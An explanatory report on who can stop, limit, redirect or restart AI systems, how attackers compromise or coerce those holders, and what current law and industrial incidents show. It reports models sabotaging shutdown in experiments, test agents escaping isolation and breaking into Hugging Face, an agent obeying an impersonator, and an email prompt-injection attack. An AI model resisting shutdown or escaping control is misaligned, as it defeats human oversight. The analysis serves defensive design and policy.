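# Shared Override Authority over AI Systems: Compromise, Coercion and Safer Designs

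## What override authority is and why it attracts attackers

Override authority is the practical or legal power to halt, limit, redirect or restart an AI system against its normal operation. A person or body with that power is an override holder, and one system can have several. Suppose a large hospital uses an AI agent to run its schedule. Unlike a chatbot, an agent has direct access to tools and acts through them. This one reads patient records, books operating theatres, assigns beds and messages staff, mostly without asking anyone first. The company that developed the underlying model can stop answering the agent's requests. The hospital can revoke the passwords and digital keys that give the agent access to patient records. A regulator can order the company or the hospital to suspend the agent. After a train crash, the city's emergency office can order the agent switched off so that people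 assign the beds instead.

Each holder can catch a danger that the others miss. The developer sees faults across all its customers, while ward staff see when the agent has double-booked an operating theatre. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) gives a further reason to include public bodies, which is that in an emergency it may be crucial for authorities to be able to shut a dangerous system down fast. But each holder also brings logins, telephone lines and employees that an attacker can exploit to stop the agent wrongly, steer it or keep it running. The legal scholar Perez points out in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that spreading the authority to stop creates more chances to impersonate someone who has it.

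The four holders can also stop different parts of the system. If the developer cuts off the model, the agent's program may still carry out instructions the model has already issued. If the hospital shuts down the program, the model continues to serve every other customer.

### Four powers under one word

Stopping, the simplest-looking of the four powers, varies a good deal in reach. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft with which an operator can halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. At the hospital, a stop could cancel one bad booking or switch off every agent in the building, including any in the pharmacy. A stop doesn't undo finished work, such as messages already sent or appointments already moved, and somebody has to take over from the agent. *How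 Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people who often reply that a computer can always be switched off tacitly assume that doing so won't create a greater hazard. That assumption is weaker when an essential service depends on the machine.

Limiting a system leaves it running with less speed, access or capability. The hospital might let the agent propose bookings but not confirm them. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, lists several such limits alongside shutdown, including throttling a system, cutting its computing power and disabling one capability. Lieu defends this graduated approach by arguing that officials now have no option between doing nothing and a shutdown with worldwide effects. Limits can also cause damage. If the agent can add bookings but no longer cancel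 them, operating theatres will stay reserved for patients who are not coming.

Redirecting a system means changing what it does while it continues to work, either by giving it new instructions or by replacing its output. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, treats this separately from the off-switch. It describes "override protocols" that replace a harmful system or its output with a safe one, as when a human makes the key choice in a high-stakes decision. The city's emergency office may well need the power to redirect the agent more than the power to stop it, because after the train crash it wants the agent to clear twenty beds, which a stopped agent can't do.

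Restarting gets the least attention. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found none that establishes who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence. Aviation regulators settled this question long ago. When the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, it set no date for the aircraft's return. It lifted the ban in 2020 after specifying corrections that operators had to complete on each aircraft before it flew again. Without such terms, the power to restart falls to whoever has the means. This matters for security because someone who can restart the hospital's agent can undo a justified stop within minutes, and someone who can block the restart can prolong a brief interruption.

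### Why attackers prefer to redirect

When an attacker stops the hospital's agent, screens freeze, staff switch to paper lists, and technicians start looking for the cause. The attacker also loses the agent's access to the records. An attacker who redirects the agent keeps that access, because the agent continues to read files and send messages under its own valid credentials, and its traffic looks much like it does on a normal day.

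Schneier on Security's *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes a demonstration in which researchers hid instructions in an email to a user whose AI assistant handled the mail. The instructions made the assistant collect sensitive data and copy the same instructions into emails it drafted later, which spread the attack to other people. The researchers didn't use an override, but someone who stole the power to redirect an AI system could also collect data and reach further victims, without having to hide instructions in an email.

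A single weak check can also protect both powers. Perez cites a documented case in which a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner, then ordered the agent to shut itself down, delete its files and transfer its administrative privileges to him. The agent complied. Because it did not verify who was asking, the stranger could take it over as easily as he could halt it. Verifying his identity would have led it to refuse all three orders.

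Some attackers only want to stop the system. An extortionist can threaten to black out the theatre schedule on a Monday morning without reading any records. But someone with the power to redirect the agent can usually also stop or limit it, if crudely, by telling it to do nothing or to do less. The power to stop or limit the agent does not include the power to redirect it, so a designer has reason to give more people the power to stop than the power to redirect.

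### Wrongful stops and failed stops

A stop can go wrong in two ways. A wrongful stop is a halt that should not have happened, whether caused by an attack, coercion or error. A failed stop is a needed halt that did not happen, came too late or was incomplete.

An escalator's emergency button requires no password or training, and the hazard is in plain sight. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station near Boston and became caught in the steps, his shirt tightening around his throat. Perez describes surveillance video in which riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. Two pulled at him briefly before moving on, but nobody pressed the marked button, though everyone had the authority to do so. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

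Washington's transit authority had worried about the opposite failure, people stopping escalators without cause. An abrupt stop can throw riders down, so officials chose not to publicise the emergency buttons, for fear of pranksters. They ordered prominent signs only after an escalator had strangled a rider whose clothing caught in it. Keeping the buttons obscure had reduced wrongful stops but delayed rescue. Passengers do misuse emergency controls. On British trains, where passengers can pull an alarm, one operator counted 219 malicious activations and more than 4,100 minutes of delay in 2018.

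Anyone who decides how easy a stop should be faces the same trade-off. Requiring an extra approval at the hospital would block some mistaken or malicious halts but also slow a halt that a patient urgently needs. Adding more holders who can each act alone would have the reverse effect. AI companies already face this choice. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), an automated monitor pages the safety, security and research teams when it identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively, within 30 minutes, that the alarm is false. The company therefore accepts some wrongful stops in exchange for fewer failed ones.

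That default helps only if the monitor raises an alarm. Axios reports a test in which Anthropic ran its own monitoring ten times against 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring caught eight of the attacks in every run and never caught 20 others. A more sensitive monitor would presumably catch more attacks, but it would also send more false alarms to the people who must decide.

Good engineering can ease this tradeoff. For ordinary halts, an escalator can use a "glide stop", which brings it to rest gently within 60 inches, about a metre and a half. If a stop hurts nobody, an unnecessary press is only a nuisance, so designers can make the button easy to press. Publicity may also help. After McCluskey's death, the Boston authority ran a campaign reminding riders of the buttons. Elevator World's *Segundo incidente en las escaleras mecánicas del MBTA* (2026) reports that when the same escalator trapped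 a woman on 31 July 2026, a fellow rider pressed the button. It took about two minutes. The campaign cost very little, though one rescue cannot prove that it worked.

The balance between failed and wrongful stops is harder to establish for AI. Perez used two language models to code incidents from a public database of AI harms and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he retained. Some of these were not failed stops, because no stop was feasible. The database will also contain few cases in which somebody halted a harmless system for no good reason, because it records harms that AI systems caused. The figure therefore supports a worry about failed stops but does not show that wrongful stops are rare.

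### Compromise, coercion and the attack surface

An attacker can control an override through its holder by compromise or coercion. Compromise is the capture of a holder's credentials, equipment or staff without the holder's consent. An attacker compromises a holder such as the hospital by tricking its night manager into revealing a password and using it to halt the agent, or by bribing a technician to halt it. Coercion is pressure, lawful or unlawful, that makes a holder use or withhold an override against its own judgment. For example, the night manager might enter the password herself because someone has threatened her family or her director has threatened her job.

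Compromise and coercion require different defences. Stronger passwords and locked-down equipment make compromise harder, but they do nothing against coercion, where an authorised person follows the correct procedure and the log shows a valid command.

Coercion can be lawful, and the shutdown it produces can be justified. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, while arguing that the government had shown no harm. The government cited a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards. Whether or not the order was justified, Anthropic used its override against its own judgment, and the shutdown affected far more people than the order covered.

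A system's attack surface is every point where an attacker could try to gain influence over it. At the hospital, it includes the four holders' accounts and staff, the telephone line the emergency office calls on, and the person who answers it. It also includes the agent's inbox and the monitoring data that holders check before they act, because a forged alarm can cause a wrongful stop and a suppressed alarm can prevent a necessary one. The stranger with the borrowed display name exploited the way the agent recognised its owner, without compromising any holder.

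### Who might attack

Criminals have the simplest motives, ransom and data. A threat to stop the system is enough for a ransom, but stealing data requires redirecting the system. States may want to disable a service during a conflict or spy quietly for years. The Triton malware, which the US Treasury has linked to a Russian government institute, targeted the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. Insiders already have access that other attackers must steal. Without touching the system, a rival firm could get a competitor's product suspended through official channels by sending the regulator a misleading complaint.

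Officials who exceed their powers are hard to defend against because their orders come through channels the holder is supposed to obey. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful AI Models?* recounts the Pentagon's attempt to blacklist Anthropic under a procurement statute. A federal judge found that the attempt was probably unlawful retaliation for protected speech. The dispute concerned government purchasing, not a shutdown, but an official with a grievance could use a halt order to retaliate in the same way.

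The last possible attacker is the AI system itself, which might disable a stop mechanism or corrupt the evidence on which its holders rely. In experiments that Perez reviews, Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models and found that some sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. The set-ups were artificial, and the rate of resistance to shutdown was about 16% on a benchmark of realistic, benign scenarios. There is also evidence from outside such experiments. In July 2026, OpenAI was running a test with some 1,200 agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. The agents found a way to communicate and reached the open internet, and 700 of them broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI, which could have halted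 the agents themselves, traced the attack to them four days later.

Different rules help different attackers. An extortionist gains when any one of many holders can stop the hospital's agent alone. An agent that resists shutdown, or a firm that profits from a dangerous one, gains when several holders must agree before it can be stopped. No single rule protects against all of them, so anyone who designs or judges such an arrangement has to decide who should hold which power, over how much of the system, and with whose agreement. The regulator might need authority over the agent in every hospital that uses it, and the night manager only over the one in her own hospital. They must also decide separately whether she may act alone at three in the morning and whether she may switch the agent back on.

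## Listing who can stop an AI system and through which channel

Anyone deciding who should hold which power over the hospital's agent first needs a list of who already holds one. The developer, the hospital, the regulator and the city's emergency office are the obvious holders, but a careful search will find others. If the hospital runs the agent on a rented server, the cloud company that owns the server can switch it off. So can anyone who gets into the hospital's account with that company, including a former technician whose login nobody cancelled.

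An inventory should record six things about each party that can stop an AI system: who it is, where in the system its halt takes effect, how much stops, what legally triggers its power, how the recipient of an order checks that the order is genuine, and who may restart the system afterwards. Existing law provides some of the first four but very little on authentication or restarting.

### Six places to halt an agent

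Perez lists six sites where someone can halt a running agent: the model, the interfaces through which the agent's program uses its tools, the server that runs the program, the servers that run the model, the chips, and the power supply. Usually several firms each control some of these sites, and a halt at any one site leaves something running.

The developer controls the model and, normally, the servers that run it, so it can stop the model from producing further output or stop the servers from answering requests. Neither step recalls instructions already issued, so forty bed assignments already in the queue could all go through.

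The hospital controls the tool interfaces and can revoke the agent's access to the booking system, but this closes only that route. The agent may retry, choose another tool or send the task through a different channel. If it still has its email account, for example, it could ask a theatre coordinator to enter the bookings by hand, and the coordinator might well do it.

Shutting down the program's server is more thorough, and either the hospital or its cloud company can do it, but someone can start the program again on another machine. To be reasonably sure the agent has stopped, the hospital would also have to revoke the agent's credentials, so that a copy started elsewhere cannot log in.

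Controlling the chips and cutting the power are less precise ways to stop a system. Perez names the chip maker or a regulator as the usual controller of the processors, but export controls govern who acquires chips, not what the chips do afterwards. Researchers have proposed chips that stop working unless someone renews their licence. A utility or a data centre can cut the power, though this may corrupt the logs that investigators need. Cutting power to the hospital would also be a poor way to stop its agent, because the emergency generators would start and the model runs somewhere else.

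This list of six sites is incomplete. When OpenAI's test agents broke out in July 2026, they communicated through a shared repository of software components that they were supposed to read but not modify. Perez counts that repository as a further site. Blocking it would have separated the agents without stopping any of them. If the hospital's scheduling agent exchanges messages with an agent in the pharmacy, the inventory should include the channel between them too.

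No law or standard that Perez examined provides for halting a system at several sites at once, or sets the order of the steps. The order can matter a good deal, because if technicians shut down the server before they save the queue, ward staff will not know which patients have a bed and which have only a request for one.

### Who can act and who can only give orders

*AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 briefing by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts possible halts into "intervention levels", which run from hardware and physical infrastructure to software and communications. Whoever has technical control at a level is its "intervention owner". The owner carries out the shutdown, but it need not have developed the AI system or own it. The hospital's cloud company is an intervention owner. The regulator can order a shutdown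 but lacks the technical control to carry it out, so it is not an intervention owner.

An inventory therefore has to link every body that gives orders to an owner who can carry them out. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that before ordering a halt, an official should establish where the incident originates, which intervention would end it with the least disruption, who owns that intervention and how to reach them, and how to verify the result. The hospital and the regulator can settle the contact details months in advance. An official who searches for the cloud company's emergency number during an incident may find one that an attacker has planted.

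Halts at the same level can vary widely in size. At the network level, an owner can block one internet address or cut the connections among many. At the infrastructure level, it can disconnect a single chip or a whole data centre. The inventory should give both the smallest and the largest halt each holder can impose, because staff will normally want the smallest, but an attacker who captures the holder can choose the largest.

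Some owners have a switch but no duty to use it when asked. Containing the Conficker worm, which began spreading across computers in November 2008, depended on voluntary cooperation among antivirus companies, internet service providers and the organisations that register domain names. Perez quotes a participant recalling that the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything". No instrument in his survey obliges the firms behind an AI deployment to cooperate in shutting it down.

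Perez's incident data suggest that the legal authority to stop an AI system is missing more often than the technology. In 632 of the 972 incidents that nobody stopped, he judged that a stop was possible but that one of the two was absent. Authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126. For systems that act autonomously, technology was missing more often, in 30 of 35 cases.

Neither figure applies easily to a hospital scheduler. Perez's coding rules treated deepfakes and similar content spread through online platforms as a legal gap, which raises the count for missing authority. Of the 30 autonomous systems that had no technical means of being stopped, 23 were vehicles or robots and six were software agents. The hospital should still check for both missing authority and missing technical means of stopping its scheduler.

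### Powers already in force

Perez surveyed forty instruments, ranging from statutes to technical standards and company policies, and found binding stop provisions in only seven. He counted a provision if it let a public authority order a halt, required a private party to stop, or required a system to be able to halt. The seven are the EU AI Act, two Korean framework acts, Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, two Chinese measures on generative and human-like AI services, and California's AI Transparency Act.

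The proportion depends heavily on how one counts. Thirteen of the forty are similar American state laws on companion chatbots, and counting them as one would make it seven of 28. Others are voluntary standards and corporate policies, which would not be expected to bind anyone. Only three of the seven provide for stopping a system in operation, and that number matters more to a designer. These are the EU Act, Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization and Vietnam's law. The other four provide for suspending a service or restricting its use.

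#### The European Union

Four provisions of the EU AI Act each give a different party a role in stopping an AI system. Under Article 14(4)(e), the provider of a high-risk system (roughly, the firm that puts it on the market) must design it so that the person overseeing it can interrupt it through a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". A safe state, which the Act does not define, is one in which the halted system and whatever depends on it do no further harm. If the hospital's agent counts as high-risk, a member of the hospital's staff should have such a button, but no public authority has the power to press it.

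Article 26(5) applies to the deployer, here the hospital. If the hospital has reason to consider that the agent may present a risk even when staff follow the provider's instructions, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the national market surveillance authority. A night manager whose director wants to keep the agent running can cite this duty. But the hospital decides for itself whether the duty has arisen, and it may know little about the model beyond what the provider has told it.

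Under Article 79, if the market surveillance authority evaluates a system and finds that it breaches the Act and presents a risk, the authority must require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall the system within a deadline of no more than fifteen working days. If the operator fails to act, the authority must itself restrict, withdraw or recall the system. "Recall" includes disabling a system already in use, so the power covers a running agent. The procedure suits a persistent fault in a product but is far too slow for an agent that is currently misassigning beds.

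Under Article 93(1)(c), the European Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Withdrawing the model beneath the hospital's agent could stop the agent and every unrelated product built on the same model.

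These legal roles can change. If the hospital puts its own name on a high-risk agent or substantially modifies it, Article 25 makes the hospital the provider of that system in place of the original supplier. Perez points out that the duty to act can therefore pass to the party less able to stop the system. An inventory should record who actually controls the system, and somebody should revise it after any rebranding or major change. The Act also takes effect in stages, so each entry needs the date its duty begins to apply.

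#### Korea and Vietnam

As written, Korea's Article 60 is quicker because an agency does not have to find a breach of the law first. Under its third paragraph, the head of a central administrative agency may request an emergency shutdown from anyone who develops, uses or provides the technology, if this is necessary to prevent imminent harm to life or body. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to.

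Two features make the Korean power hard to use safely. First, any central agency head may make the request. Perez doubts that a power spread across the whole government, with no dedicated body behind it, could meet a real emergency. An impostor could also choose from many offices to impersonate, including agencies that the recipient has never dealt with. Second, the science minister may only recommend that firms adopt emergency shutdown measures, so a company could receive a binding request to use a function that nobody required it to build.

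Perez considers Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, the most complete national allocation of responsibilities in his survey. Under Article 12, developers and providers must promptly fix, temporarily suspend or recall a system after a serious incident and notify the competent authority. Deployers and users must record the incident, report it and help fix it. State agencies can require a temporary suspension, recall or reassessment when necessary, without waiting for the company to fail first.

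#### China, the United States and private contracts

China's 2026 measures on human-like AI services require a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit functions or stop the service, and to store the relevant records. Regulators can order a provider to stop the service if it refuses to make corrections or if the circumstances are serious. Stopping the service cuts off public access but does not necessarily halt the model or any agent running on it.

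No AI-specific law in the United States lets an official halt a running system. The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models relied on export controls. California and New York require large developers to report critical safety incidents, including a model's deception of its own developer, but the officials who receive these reports gain no authority to interrupt a system.

California's AI Transparency Act comes closest. If a company licenses an AI system and alters it so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-generated, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours of discovering the change, and the company must then stop using the system. A city attorney or county counsel may sue to enforce this, and they are the only local officials with an express role in any of the seven instruments. A city emergency office that wants to stop a hospital's agent would need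 authority from elsewhere, such as general emergency law or an agreement with the hospital.

Contracts may be the quickest way to fill such gaps. TechTarget reports that some companies already add terms resembling a kill switch to their contracts with AI vendors. The hospital's contracts could require a response within ten minutes, named contacts at the developer and the cloud company, and an agreed way to check who is calling. Those terms would bind only the parties that signed them.

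#### Authentication

Perez reproduces the stopping provisions of all seven instruments, and none includes a rule for authenticating an order or securing the channel that carries it. Other provisions may help a little. Article 15 of the EU Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter their use or performance, which arguably covers the stop button. But it would not help a night manager decide whether an email that appears to come from the market surveillance authority is real.

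### The inventory filled in

The table below shows a possible first draft for the hospital. It assumes that the hospital is in an EU country, that its agent counts as high-risk and that nobody has yet tidied up the arrangements. The legal triggers come from the EU Act, and the practical details are invented.

| Holder | Site of control | Scope of a halt | Legal trigger | How the recipient authenticates an order | Who may restart |
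|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Model and its servers | One account, up to every customer | Its contract and terms of service | Staff login | The developer |
| Hospital night manager | Tool interfaces | One tool, up to the whole agent | Article 26(5) | Personal login | No rule |
| Cloud company | Program's server | One server, up to the hospital's whole account | Its contract with the hospital | Account password, or a call to the support line | Anyone with the account password |
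| Market surveillance authority | None: it orders the operator to act | The system throughout the country | Article 79 | No rule | No rule |
| European Commission | None: it makes a request to the model's provider | The model throughout the EU | Article 93(1)(c) | No rule | No rule |
| City emergency office | None: it telephones the hospital | This hospital's agent | None in the AI Act | The night manager recognises the caller's voice | No rule |
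| Electricity utility | Power supply | A building or a data centre | Its supply contract or emergency law | The utility's own procedure | The utility, after which the server may start by itself |

Filling in the table exposes problems that a list of names would hide. An attacker who steals the cloud account password can halt the agent by stopping the program's server, or undo a halt by restarting it. When the utility restores power, the server may boot and resume the agent's work without anyone deciding that it should. The city's emergency office, which may have the most urgent need to stop the agent during a disaster, relies on a night manager recognizing the caller's voice, which is a real weakness now that voices can be cloned convincingly.

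For a sound entry in the authentication column, the recipient has to confirm who issued the order and then whether that person may demand this particular halt. A real official of the emergency office might have authority over bed assignments but not over the pharmacy's agents. Perez argues that both checks, and the mechanism that carries out the stop, should work independently of the agent, so that the agent cannot decide whether a valid order applies to it or disable the means of enforcing it.

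### Proposals in the United States

Several American proposals would give new parties the power to stop an AI system. Feldgoise and colleagues list four: the AI Kill Switch Act, the Senate bill S. 5417, a House bill from Representative Kean, and an executive order that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued on 18 September 2026 to advance the creation of an AI kill switch. They note that some would let government officials order a shutdown, while others would only require companies to be able to carry one out.

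None of the federal bills had become law by October. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, reported in mid-September that Congress would almost certainly not act before the midterm elections. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on Kennedy's bill or on two other AI bills in the Senate.

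According to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Kennedy, a Republican, then sought unanimous consent to advance his AI Emergency Button Act, probably S. 5417. A single objection defeats this procedural shortcut, and Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected, which stopped the request without deciding the bill's merits. *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill* (Bolt, 2026), which sides with Paul, reports that he cited the bill's risks and the need to understand AI regulation better.

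Frazier (2026), a lawyer who studies the proposals, objects in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains unclear who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act answers at least part of each question.

#### The AI Kill Switch Act

The bill, H.R. 9917, would require companies building the most powerful AI models to be able to shut them down, and would give the Secretary of Homeland Security emergency authority to order a shutdown. In a press release from the Office of Rep. Lieu, supporters argue that no law now guarantees that these companies can shut a model down. The bill reached the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 and went to the subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection.

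Lieu's draft U.S. House bill, dated 13 July, sets two high thresholds. It covers an AI system only if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices. The company must also operate the system or a product that includes it, offer it to others, and, with its affiliates, have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. An expert TechTarget interviewed expects few companies to earn that much. The hospital would fall outside the bill, though the developer of its model might not. The Secretary would have to update these definitions every year.

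A covered company would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. When writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider graduated measures and the risk that a halt could disrupt critical infrastructure. The required capabilities do not extend to the chips or the power supply.

The Secretary could use the emergency power only after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" has occurred. One kind of covered incident is unintended conduct by a system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. Sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and loss of control would also qualify, even without injury. The draft defines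 loss of control as the pursuit of a goal that the developer or operator did not intend. Events during structured testing do not count. The Secretary could not order a halt merely because a disaster looked imminent.

The order must be proportionate to the incident. As soon as practicable, the company would have to preserve the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and its operating data, notify users as far as it can, and confirm to the Secretary that it has carried out the order. The Secretary would then verify this by audit, inspection or other forensic review. The EU Act requires parties to notify one another but does not require anyone to confirm that a system has stopped running.

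A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would remain in force meanwhile. The Secretary would have five days to decide, and failure to decide would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations. The draft sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for restarting the system.

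It also contains no requirement to secure the shutdown channel and no procedure for authenticating an order. The other provisions make this omission more serious. If an attacker sent the developer a convincing order in the Secretary's name, the company would have a strong incentive to shut the model down before checking the order, because $20 million a day would be at stake and it would have no right to pause the order while disputing it. The duty to confirm compliance might expose the forgery, since the department would hear about an order it never issued, but only after the shutdown had taken effect. If the company sent its confirmation to a reply address in the forged order, the department would not hear from it at all.

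Congress could fix this by adding a sentence that requires the department and each company to agree on a verified channel in advance. The Secretary might also be able to fix it without an amendment, through the annual rules on shutdown capability. The draft would also require the department to publish shutdown standards within 180 days. These could describe how to authenticate an order, but they would be voluntary.

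## Learning from attacks on industrial stop functions and official access channels

Refineries, railways and power companies have had stop functions for much longer than AI companies. Attackers have forged their signals, taken over their operators' controls and tampered with the devices that stop a process automatically. Attackers have also compromised the equipment that telephone companies use to let police listen to suspects' calls. These cases show how attackers reach such powers and which precautions limited the damage, although a hospital could not use them to work out how many people should be able to stop its scheduling agent.

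### Why a refinery has a second controller

Suppose a refinery heats crude oil in a furnace. An ordinary control system adjusts the fuel and the flow all day to keep temperature and pressure near their targets. A separate safety instrumented system brings the process to a safe state when readings pass set limits. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency, lists its parts as sensors, a "logic solver" that checks their readings against the limits, and devices such as valves that carry out the response. If the pressure climbs too far, the logic solver shuts the fuel valve without waiting for a person, although voting rules may require several sensors or processors to agree first. The engineers who can reprogram the logic solver have override authority here, because they decide when it will act.

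The second controller is useful only if it still works when the first one fails. If one computer did both jobs, a single crash could overheat the furnace and disable the shutdown. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one flaw or event defeats several holders or safeguards at once. *Integrated and Separate* (2017), guidance from The 61508 Association, an industry group on safety standards, gives five reasons for separating the two systems and lists avoiding common-cause failure first. Another reason is security, since a change to the ordinary system should not be able to alter the safety system. Separation also lets engineers change the ordinary control software, which they do far more often than they change safety software, without disturbing the safety system.

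Plants separate the two systems to different degrees. In the oldest arrangement, the systems share no network or engineering workstation and often come from different suppliers. Many newer plants connect both to one network, and some let engineers program both from the same workstation. A few run both on a single controller. The 61508 Association warns that security risks increase with integration. It also notes that the same team may end up programming and maintaining both systems, a weakness that a wiring diagram would not show. *The impact of safety instrumented system isolation*, published by ISA, a society of automation engineers, reports that regulation has been pushing plant owners towards partial or full isolation.

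The hospital faces a similar choice. If staff stop the scheduling agent by sending it a message, the stop depends on the agent working properly. If they revoke its credentials from a separate server, they can stop even a faulty agent. But if an administrator uses the same password for the agent and that server, an attacker who steals it can control both.

### Triton: tampering with the automatic stop

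Petro Rabigh, a refining and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast, relied on safety controllers from Schneider Electric. Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022) describes how intruders reached the controllers. By May 2017 the intruders had entered the company's office network through a badly configured firewall. They used stolen administrator logins to move into the plant's control network, then to a workstation that engineers used to program the safety controllers. They then installed the Triton malware. E&E News, which reconstructed the case from interviews and unpublished documents, reports that the intruders could overwrite only controllers that staff had left in programming mode.

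On 2 June one controller tripped and halted the refinery. Schneider's specialists tested it on site and in their laboratory and found nothing very unusual. The engineers blamed a mechanical fault, and the refinery restarted after a week. On the evening of 4 August six controllers shut the plant down again, although the control room's screens showed nothing wrong. Redundant processors inside the controllers had failed a check that they were running matching program code, so the controllers defaulted to a safe shutdown. The plant stayed offline for ten days and lost about $938,000 in revenue.

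The intruders probably wanted neither shutdown. Tripwire's *New Triton attack framework targeting ICS systems*, relaying an analysis by the security company FireEye, notes that they could already have stopped the plant through its ordinary control system. The indictment in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* alleges that they meant to keep the safety system from working while the plant appeared to run normally, which would have let them cause damage and injuries. On that account, they wanted the safety system to fail when it was needed, but bugs in their malware made it shut the plant down twice before they were ready. Had the controllers kept running on mismatched code, the refinery would have avoided ten days of lost production in August, but the intruders might have stayed hidden until they were ready to cause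 an accident.

The intrusion continued after it was discovered. When the company changed its passwords and began sending login codes by text message, the intruders altered the phone numbers in its contact lists to capture the codes. The hospital's list of people to call in an emergency therefore needs the same protection as its passwords. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) adds that the intruders later broke into a file server again to learn how the plant had responded.

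Schneider released a corrected version of the controller in June 2018, but nearly four years later the FBI warned that older versions remained in use. It advised plants to isolate their safety networks, lock the controllers in cabinets, audit the physical keys that switch them into programming mode and display an alarm whenever a controller is in that mode. Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues (2022), in *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study*, fault the refinery for poorly isolating its safety network and recommend safeguards that contain no software, such as pressure relief valves. The hospital's nearest equivalent is a printed list of beds and operating times, which nobody can alter over a network.

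A physical key also separates the right to press an emergency stop from the right to change the conditions under which the controller acts. A single password often grants both. The hospital could likewise let any ward manager halt the agent but require a technician to be physically present before anyone changes the halt function.

### Ukraine: using the operators' own switches

On 23 December 2015, intruders cut power to customers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. The override holders were the control-room operators, who could open circuit breakers remotely to isolate part of the network. Months earlier, the intruders had tricked employees into opening infected email attachments, then collected staff logins for remote access. During the attack, some operators watched the intruders move the cursor on their screens and open breakers, and could not stop them. About 225,000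 customers lost power, according to the main public analysis, published in 2016 by the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, and the American electricity industry's information-sharing centre.

The intruders also tried to prolong the outage. They wiped computers, disabled equipment that linked the control rooms to the substations, and flooded a call centre with calls so that customers could not get through. They had cut the power through the companies' own control software. The FBI attributes the blackout to the KillDisk malware, but KillDisk only wiped the computers. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within hours.

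The attack of 17 December 2016, on a substation north of Kyiv that belonged to the national grid company, needed less human effort because the malware itself sent the commands to open the breakers. Part of the capital lost power for about an hour. Jeffries and colleagues describe the program, known as Industroyer or CrashOverride, as modular and specific to the electricity industry, so its makers could adapt it for use elsewhere.

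Joe Slowik, then at the security company Dragos, argued in 2019 that besides cutting the power, the attackers tried to disable the relays that protect equipment from dangerous currents, so that engineers hurrying to restore power would damage that equipment. That part of the attack failed. If Slowik is right, the attackers cut the power mainly to provoke a dangerous restart.

Ukraine's defenders later got better at catching such attacks early. In April 2022 the country's computer emergency response team and the security company ESET reported foiling an attack that used a new version of Industroyer. In the earlier attacks, recovery depended on crews who could still operate the equipment by hand. The hospital has that protection only while enough of its staff remember how to assign beds without the agent. Its staff also can't drive to the equipment, as the crews drove to the substations, because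 the model runs on servers the hospital does not own.

### Polish trains: a stop signal that anyone could send

Polish train crews and dispatchers are authorized to send a "radio-stop" signal that applies the emergency brakes on trains within range. In August 2023, anyone who could transmit the signal could stop trains, because the trains did not check who had sent it. Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023) reported that false signals had stopped or delayed nearly 100 trains in at least four regions, and that a simple walkie-talkie was apparently enough to send one. TVN24's *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms* reported that false signals stopped another 25 passenger trains on 29 August.

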